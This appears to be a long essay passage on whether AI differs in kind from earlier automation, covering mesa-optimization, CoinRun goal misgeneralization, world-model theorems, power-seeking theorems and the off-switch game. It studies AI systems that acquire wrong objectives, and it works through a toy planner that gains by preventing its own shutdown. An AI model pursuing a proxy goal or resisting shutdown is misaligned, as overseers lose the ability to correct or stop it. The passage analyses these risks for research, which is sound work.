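Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers (draughts). A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, each with a fixed weight. A learning program also stops from time to time to review the record of past games and work out which weights are most closely associated with winning. Wiener reported that after some hours of this, the program could beat the person who had programmed it.

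Wiener worried that machines act faster than people can follow, so we may find out too late that we should have switched one off. He also feared that we would give machines the wrong purpose. If a machine runs a bottle factory for maximum output, the owner may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns to fight from war games may win on points at the cost of national survival if the game's rules for victory don't match what the country wants. Wiener wrote that if a machine is too fast to interrupt, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it."

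Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program at IBM, replied in Science that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote (Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are either ones the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer also specified. He had not changed his mind when he sent comments to the mathematician P. R. Masani (Samuel, 1981). In them he praised an earlier paper in which Wiener had written that the danger in machines was that of our own stupidities in material form. But he dismissed Wiener's later warnings as an "almost paranoid obsession" and thought events had largely shown them to be unjustified.

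Wiener and Samuel disagreed less than their tone suggests. Both assumed that somebody puts a purpose into the machine, though Wiener doubted that we would choose it well. The bottle factory did what its owner had told it to, so Samuel could have accepted the story and added that the owner should have thought harder about the instructions.

Samuel's reply applies to modern training, but it gives little reassurance. A training program follows its programmer's rules exactly, and those rules determine the network's objective from the score, but the objective need not resemble the score. Samuel's own program had a mild form of this problem. It picked moves by a learned weighted sum of factors, which stood in for winning and could be a poor substitute. Wiener noted that the program was clumsy in the endgame because it used the same strategy throughout, and factors that served well on a crowded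 board mattered less on an empty one. But people had chosen every factor and Samuel could look up its weight, whereas a neural network has no such list of human-chosen factors and their weights.

### How a network could acquire the wrong objective

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the modern version of the worry in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Their argument has four main steps.

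1. Training selects a network by how well its behaviour scores, and takes no direct account of what the network is aiming at.
2. Some networks that score well may choose their actions by searching for whatever best serves an objective represented inside them.
3. Several different objectives produce the same behaviour on the training data.
4. So the objective a network acquires may differ from the score, and the difference may appear only in situations unlike those in training.

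"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a network of the kind in step 2 a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" being Greek for below, as "meta" is for above). The score is its base objective, and the goal of its own search is its mesa-objective. An optimizer must search for ways to achieve something, not just have an effect. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do that.

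Step 1 can be written in two lines:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and π for a policy. In the first line, training picks the parameters whose policy is best by the score, O_base. In the second, the network picks the policy that is best by its own objective, O_mesa. The network's objective affects training only through the policy it leads to, so two networks with different objectives and the same policy get the same score. This follows almost by definition. Developers sometimes select on a network's internals, for example by penalising large parameters, but Hubinger and colleagues describe such selection as very coarse.

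Step 2 is more speculative, because a network could score well with a mass of fixed habits and no search. The argument for search is that habits don't stretch. Suppose training has P units of selecting power to spend, and the network must handle N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Building a network that can do x units of its own searching in each situation costs f(x). Whatever is left goes into habits, spread over all N situations, so each situation gets

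(P − f(x))/N + x.

Let P be 10,000 and, for illustration, let f(x) be x². With 2 kinds of situation, the best choice is x = 1, and habits supply nearly 5,000 units to each while searching supplies 1. With 100 kinds, the best choice is x = 50, and habits supply 75 units while searching supplies 50. With 200 kinds, it is x = 100, and searching supplies all 100 units. Hubinger and colleagues rightly call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it shows why a machine that meets endless new situations might come to work out its actions afresh, while a valve controller has no need to.

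For step 3, they imagine an agent that is rewarded during training for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores in these mazes, but adding mazes with blue doors to the training would distinguish them. Their second example is harder to resolve. Pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else lights it, and the delay in the reward shows that the score depends on the lamp. But an agent whose goal is to press the button and one whose goal is to light the lamp both press as often as they can, so training, which selects on behaviour, can't favour one over the other.

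Hubinger and colleagues conclude that most mesa-optimizers with good scores will have the wrong objective, because many objectives fit the data and only one is right. This inference is weaker than it looks, because training heavily favours some of the solutions that fit, and the right objective might be among them.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) gives reasons to expect a proxy, meaning an objective that differs from the score but correlates with it in training. One reason is that proxies save work. If people cared only about spreading their genes, a child who stubbed a toe would have to reason that this slightly lowered its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Caring about pain gets much the same result without that reasoning. The paper offers evolution only as an analogy. It also says that the systems of the day certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and that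 it was unknown whether later ones would.

### The CoinRun experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave what has become the standard example. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained a neural network to play it from the pixels on the screen, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The program that built the levels made each one different but always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

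After the agent became good at the game, the researchers moved the coin to random places that the agent could still reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, avoiding the enemies and obstacles as skilfully as before.

They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that had lost its abilities would have fallen into a pit. To make the distinction exact, they used the comparison between agents and devices that Orseau and colleagues devised in 2018. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was an agent when it reliably headed for the goal's old location, but only 0.07 when it had memorised one route and got stuck if its starting point changed.

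Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent's goal was to reach the wall. Their training method uses a network with two parts: an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were highest near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers then built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent guided by it should have stopped there or turned back. On all 114 occasions when the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. So the score depended on the coin, the critic's estimate depended on the wall, and the actor moved right, but no one could have told these objectives apart on the training levels.

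The same thing happened in other games. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another, trained to reach a yellow line, had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of the trials that were counted. It is not clear that this agent was wrong, since nothing in its training settled whether colour or shape mattered.

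The experiment also gives some reason for optimism, because the agent pursued the coin far better when just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in levels with a moved coin, without any information about rewards there, and came to pursue the coin correctly. But the first two remedies depend on someone thinking to vary the coin's position. Knowing what to vary is easy in a game with one coin, and much harder when nobody knows which features of the training data happen to occur together.

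None of this requires mesa-optimization. Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate it, and the CoinRun agent may well act on habit alone. So even if step 2 of the argument fails, the conclusion can survive in a milder form, since a network that searches would presumably do more with a wrong objective than one that only runs to the right.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that AI is grown rather than crafted. Engineers understand the training process, but they can't tell from the resulting parameters what the system will pursue. This is a fair description of CoinRun, where no programmer wrote "move right". But something that is grown can still turn out as intended. Farmers get wheat without designing it gene by gene. Yudkowsky and Soares also need the claim that what grows will differ from what the developers wanted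 in ways that matter, and the metaphor is no evidence for that.

### Wrong setpoints

Those who side with Samuel could reply to CoinRun that people have always given machines wrong objectives. Someone sets the thermostat to 30 by mistake, or a manager tells the factory to maximise bottles. On this view, learning adds one more way for a machine to end up with the wrong objective.

Hubinger and colleagues would call a wrong setpoint a failure of outer alignment, because the objective people wrote down isn't the one they wanted. A failure of inner alignment is a gap between the written objective and the one the network learns. A trained system can have both failures at once, whereas a thermostat can have only the first.

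Langosco and colleagues point out that a system with a badly written score does well on it while doing something nobody wanted, whereas goal misgeneralization leads to a low score. This makes goal misgeneralization somewhat easier to detect, because anyone who keeps computing the score after release will see it fall. The CoinRun agent's score, for example, would drop as soon as the coin was moved. But many scores are available only in training. A developer who paid people to rate a model's answers in training won't pay them to rate every answer it gives to the public.

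The objection is right that the harm may be the same, since the owner of the bottle factory is bankrupt either way. But he could have found his mistake by reading the instruction in the control room. The equivalent instruction in CoinRun, "10 for the coin", is correct, so reading it would have falsely reassured him.

### Whether current models have a stable objective

All of this assumes that a trained system pursues something consistently, which large language models may not do. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether these models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being "a hot mess", behaving differently from one attempt to the next.

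They gave each model the same task at least thirty times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its attempts scatter around that average. They defined error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its mistakes have no consistent direction.

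One of their tasks was fixing faults in real software, where unit tests (small automatic checks) show whether the repair worked. Suppose a model passes a single test with probability p, and count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which here equals p. So a test that the model passes 60 per cent of the time has an error of 0.4, with 0.16 from bias and 0.24 from variance, and an error-incoherence of 0.6. Over many tests, if each counts equally, error-incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass on a new attempt.

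Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repair and questions about AI safety. Their clearest finding was that the longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so they also compared attempts at the same question, split at the median length. Variance made up a substantially larger share of the error in the longer attempts, although these were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

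Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions and, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bigger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably. Averaging many answers to a question reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number averaged, but an agent can't average over actions it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

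They concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, this would considerably strengthen the continuum view, because the record of automation is about industrial accidents, which engineers have long experience of containing.

Critics on the forum LessWrong objected at once. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), argued that the definition has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. An almost perfect model whose few errors are random counts as highly incoherent, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as coherent. He also objected that failing through lack of ability is different from failing through a tendency to pursue a different goal. The unit tests support this objection, because a test that a model never passes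 counts entirely as bias, whether the model is pursuing a different goal or can't write the code.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* offers a different explanation for the link between reasoning length and scatter. For many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the answers than a short one can. The scatter would then come from the questions, and we could infer little about the models from it.

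In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the researchers behind the study agreed that parts of their blog post had overstated the study's implications, and they revised the post. One suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a better name for what they had measured. They stood by the main result. One replied that developers work hard to reduce the total error but don't really try to control how it divides between bias and variance, so it is worth measuring what the remaining failures look like.

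That defence is reasonable, but the study has a limit that matters more here than the name. Bias can only be measured against a known right answer, so the researchers measured it only on tasks that had one, and they believed that none of those tasks had a seriously flawed score. The CoinRun agent would have shown little bias on its training levels, but when the coin is moved, nearly all its error is bias, because it repeatedly runs past the coin. Tests that resemble training can't show whether a model is a hot mess or has a steady objective that happens to have matched the score so far. Hägele and colleagues expect that when developers train on a badly chosen score, the error from that choice will come to dominate as models improve and the other errors shrink.

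*Utility Engineering*, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published in 2025, suggests the opposite. They repeatedly asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and looked for a utility function (a single scale of value) that would explain their choices. They reported that such a scale fitted the choices of larger models better, and took this as a sign that the models had value systems of their own.

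The dispute is over what the answers measure. A model forced to choose between two outcomes will pick one even if it has no preference, and its choice may depend on the wording of the question or the order of the options. A model can also answer a questionnaire consistently without acting on its answers, as people often do. A better test would be to give a model a task as an agent, let it trade some success at the task for an outcome its answers favored, and check whether it does.

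The two results are compatible, because a model might have orderly stated preferences and still make scattered mistakes when repairing software. Neither result settles whether current models pursue a stable goal across many situations.

### Designing the objective and learning the rest

If learning the objective causes the trouble, one option is for designers to specify it instead, as Yann LeCun proposed in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). In his design, the machine learns a model of the world, uses it to predict the results of possible actions, and picks the actions with the lowest cost. The basic costs come from a built-in module that training can't change. This is model predictive control with a learned model, and it would restore much of what people like about thermostats, since anyone could read in the design what the machine is built to minimise.

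In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues had considered a similar design, in which programmers write a powerful search by hand and combine it with a learned prediction of the score. They thought this would avoid some of the ways a network can acquire a wrong objective. But they added that the learned prediction is still uncertain in situations unlike training, so the design doesn't guarantee safety by itself.

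This problem arises in two places in LeCun's design. The fixed costs apply to things such as a coin or a person in distress, and unless the designers can define these directly in terms of pixels, they must rely on a learned recogniser to find them. The design also includes a trainable critic, which estimates costs too far ahead for the machine to work out step by step. The critic in CoinRun had much the same job. It learned to predict a reward that the designers had specified exactly and correctly, but it ended up assigning value to the wall.

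Still, the proposal would be an improvement, because an engineer could compare the critic's predictions with the actual cost and correct the critic when they differ. An ordinary language model has no separate part that holds its objective, so an engineer can't make this comparison. LeCun's proposal would not solve Wiener's problem, though. A cost that people write down and can read may still be the wrong one, and a machine that plans well will pursue it more effectively than a bottle factory could.

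### What reading the design no longer tells us

Dydek and colleagues could rebuild the MH-96 decades after the crash and know its objective from its design. When a system's objective is learned, engineers can tell from the design only how the system was scored during training. To find the objective, they have to study the trained network, either by interpreting its parameters or by observing its behavior.

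Behaviour is a poor guide to a learned objective unless the tests vary the right things. Suppose the CoinRun agent had collected the coin in all of 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. By the rule of three, its developers could have been 95 per cent confident that it failed in fewer than 3 of every 100,000 such levels. They would have been correct, but the agent would still have run past most of the coins they moved. They would have learned far more about its objective from a few dozen levels with the coin elsewhere.

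Controllers have a good record partly because people could read a setpoint and correct it. A learned objective weakens that protection, but it doesn't remove the limits on what a machine can do or, by itself, stop people from switching the machine off. The CoinRun agent had the wrong objective but could do no harm with it, because it could only run and jump in a video game. An agent that only moves right also won't resist being unplugged, because its policy doesn't take that possibility into account.

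## World models and planning

A system can account for the possibility of being unplugged only if it has some information about the results of its actions. Thermostats seem to have no world model for predicting those results, and so no way to plan. People who doubt that past automation tells us much about AI treat this as one of the clearest differences between thermostats and AI.

The difference is hard to pin down, partly because people use the term "world model" so loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds that researchers apply it to simulators, video generators and much else, and adds that even a policy can be regarded as containing an implicit model. By a standard that low, a thermostat may also have a model.

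### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, the cyberneticists Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have proved that success in regulating a system implies the existence of a model of it, whether someone built the model deliberately or it developed as the regulator improved.

Their proof uses three variables. S is the state of the system, such as the weather around a house, and each state has some probability. R is the regulator's response, which may involve chance. Together they fix the outcome, Z = ψ(R, S), such as the temperature indoors. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcome,

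H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more varied. The best regulator makes it as small as possible.

Suppose that three kinds of weather are equally likely. A regulator produces the right temperature in two of them, but in the third it chooses at random, with equal probability, between a setting that works and one that leaves the house cold. The right temperature then has a probability of 5/6, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chose the working setting, the entropy would be zero. The general proof shows that whenever a regulator's random choices lead to different outcomes in the same state, shifting probability towards the more common outcome lowers the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator may still choose at random between two settings that both work, but Conant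 and Ashby count this as unnecessary complexity. Without it, the response is a fixed function of the state, R = h(S), and they call such a regulator a model of the system.

This is a very weak sense of "model". The forum post *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) points out that a regulator can satisfy the theorem by doing the same thing whatever happens. For example, a roof keeps the floor dry by responding the same way to all weather. A constant function is still a function, so by this theorem the roof is a model of the weather. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, notes that the proof also gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the state, so a device that only copied its input would count as a model too. He wrote that he might never have seen a more misleading title and summary on a mathematics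 paper.

It is also doubtful whether the theorem covers thermostats. In the comments on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, one reader objected that a room thermostat, like every controller that senses the variable it controls, measures the outcome and not the weather. Conant and Ashby had considered such devices and thought them primitive, because they can respond to an error only after it occurs. In their example, if a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when icy air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin trigger the extra heating before the blood cools.

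Wentworth's repaired version of the theorem is more useful than the original. He considers a regulator that receives some information, stores part of it, and then receives information about which of many tasks it faces before it acts. Suppose it should store no more than it needs, and the tasks are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system call for different actions in at least one task. The best regulator then has to store exactly the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the system's possible states. On this account, a regulator needs a model to handle varied tasks but not to succeed at a single one, which is all a thermostat has to do.

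Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, kept the original theorem's sweeping conclusion but changed its meaning. They proved that whenever a device keeps things within acceptable limits, an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about the environment, which the device updates as information comes in. As in Dennett's intentional stance, these beliefs depend on the observer as much as on the device. They may also be trivial, as with a roof whose only belief would be that there is some kind of weather.

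### What an integrator stores

Control engineers have a more exact result, the internal model principle. In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) gives an informal version: to track a signal well, a controller has to contain a model of whatever process produces that signal. He and Bruce Francis had proved a version for linear systems in the 1970s. In *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, Sontag (2003) explains that "model" here means that a system that cancels a whole class of disturbances must contain a part that could generate every disturbance in the class by itself. The theorems need a further condition, because a system whose output is always zero contains no such part. Francis and Wonham required the controller to keep working when the system it controls changes.

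To cancel any constant disturbance, a controller therefore needs a part that can produce any constant output. An integrator, the accumulating term that brought the heated room back to 20 degrees, can do this because it adds nothing to its sum when the error is zero, so its output stays constant.

The room's controller has no outdoor thermometer, but its integrator stores a number that follows the outdoor temperature. When the street is at 0 degrees and the room has settled at 20, the room loses 2 degrees an hour. The error is zero, so the proportional term supplies nothing and the accumulating term supplies all 2 degrees an hour of heating. If the street falls to −10, the loss rises to 3 degrees an hour, and the accumulating term eventually rises to 3 as well. Multiplying that term by ten and subtracting the result from 20 gives the outdoor temperature.

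Such models are very common. *Regulation without calibration* (Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues, 2025) calls integral control the reason that most industrial controllers exist. But the models are poor, because an integrator in effect treats any disturbance to the room as permanent. If the street is 5 degrees warmer than average in the afternoon and 5 degrees colder at night, in a smooth daily wave, the integrator always responds a little late, and the room drifts nearly half a degree either side of 20. To cancel the wave completely, the controller would need a component that oscillates once every 24 hours. An integrator needs no calibration, but this component would, as Sepulchre and colleagues point out, have to match the real cycle exactly, which is seldom realistic.

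An integrator therefore holds information about the world without having a world model in the sense used here. Its value tracks how fast the room is losing heat now, but that value alone isn't enough to predict what would happen if the heater's output were different. Leveson's process model for a thermostat consists of one reading and an assumption that heating warms the room, which adds very little to this.

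### Planning in refineries

Model predictive control does involve a world model, and it involves planning too. At each step the controller measures the plant and then looks for the sequence of actions u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} that minimises

Σ (rᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ Σ (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)²,

where yᵢ is the output that the model predicts i steps ahead, rᵢ is the setpoint for that step, and N is the horizon, the number of steps that the controller looks ahead. The second sum penalises abrupt changes in the actions, and λ sets how heavily. The search considers only sequences that respect the plant's limits, such as the range of a valve or the pressure that a vessel can stand. The controller carries out u₀, discards the rest of the plan, measures again and starts over.

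A planner can model the heated room in hourly steps, with the street at 0 degrees. Each hour the room keeps nine tenths of its temperature and gains up to 4 degrees from the heater. The room is at 15 degrees at five in the morning and must reach 20 by eight. The plan that leaves as much of the heating as possible until the end adds 1.8 degrees in the first hour and 4 in each of the next two, which takes the room to 15.3, 17.8 and 20. So at five o'clock the planner adds slightly more than the 1.5 degrees that would hold the room at 15, because it predicts that the room would otherwise be too cold at eight. A proportional controller wouldn't add this extra heat at five, because the room is exactly at its night-time setpoint and there is no error.

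Engineers at Shell used a method of this kind, dynamic matrix control, in refineries in the 1970s. They built the model from tests in which they moved one valve and recorded how temperatures and flows responded over the following hours. The resulting matrix of numbers is enough to predict how the plant responds to any sequence of valve movements, as long as the plant is roughly linear.

Refinery controllers have planned over world models for about fifty years, so this ability does not make AI different in kind from all earlier automation. Refinery engineers also chose which variables went into the model. They chose temperatures and flows, and the model contained nothing about the operators, the company or the computer that the controller ran on.

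### What a general agent must contain

Nobody chooses the variables for a trained network in this way, and most networks have no separate part labelled as a model. Some roboticists thought that capable machines could work without one. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it directly. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues set out to prove that any agent beyond a certain level of generality must have a world model.

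They consider an environment with a finite number of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent can see the state, and it can get from any state to any other. It receives goals made of sub-goals, to be reached in sequence or as alternatives. In their example, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

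A bounded goal-conditioned agent is one that satisfies

(agent's chance of achieving the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × (best possible chance)

for every goal up to depth n. Here δ is the failure rate, which is relative to what is achievable. If the best possible agent would achieve some goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.04 must achieve it at least 48 per cent of the time. The definition makes no assumption about how the agent works or whether its preferences are rational.

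Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can work out an estimate of each probability P, and that the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, this error bound is about 0.10 at a depth of 50 and about 0.01 at a depth of 5,000. Greater depth matters more than a low failure rate. Even an agent with δ = 0.9, which may achieve only a tenth of what is possible, must contain estimates accurate to within about 0.03 if it performs that well on goals of depth 5,000.

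The proof works like finding out a gambler's beliefs by offering bets. Suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of attempts. We give the agent a choice of two goals. It can step left, then try the door fifty times and have it open at most k times, or step right, then try it fifty times and have it open more than k times. Its first step commits it to one of the goals. The best first step is right when k is 34 or less, and left when k is 35 or more. By changing k and watching where the agent switches, we learn that the door's probability of opening is close to 35/50. An agent that is good but not perfect may choose wrongly when the two bets are nearly equally likely to succeed, so the estimate has some error.

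The guarantee is weak for rare events. For a 1-in-1,000 event, the error bound at depth 50 is about 0.0065, more than six times the event's probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. Even at depth 5,000, the error bound is about two thirds of the true probability. Very capable agents may therefore still have no information about unusual accidents.

The result also doesn't apply to myopic agents, which are concerned only with the immediate outcome of their next action. In their second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that nobody can recover even rough probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only at such immediate goals. The agent needs to know at most which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. This fits the simplest controllers well. A thermostat that switches the heat on when the room is cold works if heating warms the room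 at all.

To test the first theorem, the researchers generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. Agents trained for longer could handle deeper goals, and the researchers recovered more accurate models from them. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the bound suggests. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. The result is encouraging, but a 20-state environment is tiny, and a language-model agent sees only part of a world that keeps changing.

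Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the restrictions, so his theorems cover agents that see only part of the environment and agents that choose partly at random. Randomness makes the estimates worse. At depth 101, with P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, his bound for random agents is about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for deterministic agents in the original result. His bound also requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between two bets, exactly one of which must come true, always gets at least half of the best possible chance without any information about the door. Cifuentes also reduced the number of goals that an agent must be good at, so the result covers less general agents too.

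These theorems are much stronger than Conant and Ashby's, because the model they establish is enough to predict what the environment will do. They show that the policy contains this information but, as Richens and colleagues say, not that the agent uses it to plan. If a navigator had memorised the best heading for every position and destination, someone could work out the currents by asking him the right questions, though he might never think about currents. Richens and colleagues also cite growing evidence that some networks with no built-in planner have learned to plan.

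They also see the result as good news for safety. Several proposals for controlling AI need an accurate model of the agent's surroundings to check its plans, and people may be unable to build one for surroundings they don't understand. If a capable agent must contain such a model, people could try to extract it from the agent.

Engineers can keep something out of a refinery controller's model by leaving out the variable. The results show that they don't have this choice with a trained agent, because an agent that performs well across many long tasks in an environment has to contain a model of that environment, whatever the environment includes.

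### Selection and control

Whether such an agent also plans depends on what happens inside it. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI researcher Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of process that people call optimisation. A selection process, such as training a neural network, can try any of its options, gets a score for each, and is judged only on the one it finally returns. A control process, such as guiding a heat-seeking missile, gets a single path through the world, and every decision along the way counts.

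Demski's series of examples begins with bottle caps, which have no real sensors or actuators. Thermostats have both, and correct whatever error the sensor shows. He treats plants as very complex thermostats that achieve complicated goals without any apparent representation of a target. A guided missile may have a simple world model that tracks its target's location, but it probably calculates its course from a formula and doesn't search. Chess programs are controllers too, since every move in the game counts, but they choose each move by searching through a great many possible continuations. Demski says that putting a selection process inside a control process like this is the best way we know to build very powerful controllers.

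Model predictive control belongs at the chess end of the series, so the series doesn't run from feedback controllers at one end to AI at the other. It also has no obvious dividing line. In their paper on mesa-optimizers, Hubinger and colleagues called a system an optimizer only if it searches internally. Demski thinks that systems become agent-like somewhere before that stage. In his view, a system that works like a plant or a thermostat might do severe damage in pursuit of the wrong goal, though it wouldn't first work out a plan to mislead people.

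The boundary between searching and not searching is also less firm than the chess program makes it seem. When a plant is linear and none of its limits is reached, engineers can solve the minimisation in model predictive control once, in advance, and store the answer as a fixed gain. The resulting controller behaves exactly like the planner without comparing possible actions. The difference shows only when something changes, such as when the model is corrected or a limit is added. The planner takes the change into account in its next action, while the fixed gain stays wrong until an engineer recalculates it.

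A planner with a poor model is also a poor controller, however thorough its search. Demski describes the difference between the two kinds of process as one between map and territory: the search finds the best option on the map, but how good that option is depends on the territory.

### When a planner gains by preventing shutdown

A very simple planner can have a reason to avoid being switched off, without any instinct for survival. Suppose that a system earns 1 point for every step that it runs. After step 5 there is a 50 per cent chance that someone shuts it down for good. The system can prevent this at a cost of 1 point. If it looks H steps ahead, where H is at least 5, it expects

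5 + 0.5(H − 5) points if it does nothing, and H − 1 points if it prevents the shutdown.

| Horizon (steps) | Does nothing | Prevents shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 20 | 12.5 | 19 |

At a planning horizon of 7 steps the two options are equal, and at longer horizons the system does better by preventing the shutdown. The advantage changes by only half a point with each extra step, but the behaviour switches completely. In Adler's terms this is a superficial difference in kind, but it matters to the people trying to stop the machine. They would have had no warning of the switch from a long record of planners with horizons of 5, 6 and 7.

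More generally, if the shutdown comes after step k with probability p, and preventing it loses c points, the system prevents it when H is greater than k + c/p. A 5 per cent chance of shutdown would raise the threshold from 7 steps to 25. At the original probability, reducing the loss from one point to a tenth of a point would lower the threshold from 7 steps to 5.2.

A refinery controller would not resist its operators, however long its planning horizon, because its model has no variable for being switched off and none of its valves can prevent that. To plan to resist shutdown, a system needs a long horizon, an objective that is better served by running longer, a model in which shutdown can happen, and an action that makes shutdown less likely. Engineers left the last two out of refinery controllers without having to think about it. A general agent that works on computers may well have both,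 because the programs that start and stop software are part of the environment in which it has to perform well.

The objective is the weakest part of the example, because the example assumes that the system earns something for every step it runs. If it earned a single point for finishing a report by step 4, it would gain nothing by preventing a shutdown after step 5. The argument needs some reason to expect objectives that reward every step.

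### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, offers such a reason. It examines what is optimal for most objectives rather than for one hand-picked objective. Suppose an agent can let itself be shut down, which leads to one final outcome, or carry on and choose among three others. Of all the ways to assign four different values to these outcomes, a quarter give shutdown the highest value, so carrying on is best in the other three quarters. If carrying on leaves 99 outcomes open, it is best in 99 per cent of the assignments. The theorems extend this counting to environments in which one choice keeps open options equivalent to all those the other offers, plus some more. They apply to shutdown when the agent cares enough about the distant future, so the horizon matters here too.

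Critics largely accept the mathematics but question how far it applies to machines that people actually build. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), also considered agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that rational agents of this kind tend to leave less to chance, keep the desires they have, and make choices that give them more choices later. He found no such general tendency towards other aims, such as acquiring resources, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had expected almost any intelligent agent to share. Gallow concluded that the tendencies he found give at best weak support to the view that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

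David Thorstad, also a philosopher, argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems of this kind don't establish that artificial agents are likely to disempower humanity. In Turner's sense, an agent has more power when it has more options, such as when it keeps three outcomes open instead of one. Taking control away from people would require many further steps, each of which must be possible and worthwhile for the agent.

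Another difficulty is that training doesn't draw objectives at random. Developers reward their systems for doing what users ask, which includes stopping when told to. Even if most possible objectives favour carrying on, training might reliably produce one that doesn't. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli addressed a related weakness in a later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), by dropping the requirement that the agent be optimal. But they still counted over possible settings of a decision-maker, and how often training arrives at each setting has to be measured by experiment.

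The theorems show that a planner can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody has built a wish to survive into it. They are much less useful for estimating how often this will happen.

### The off-switch game

If planners resist shutdown because it scores worse on their own objective, designers might try to make an agent uncertain about what that objective is. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, models this idea with a robot whose objective is to satisfy a human's preferences, which it doesn't know exactly. The robot can take an action with value U to the human at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off otherwise.

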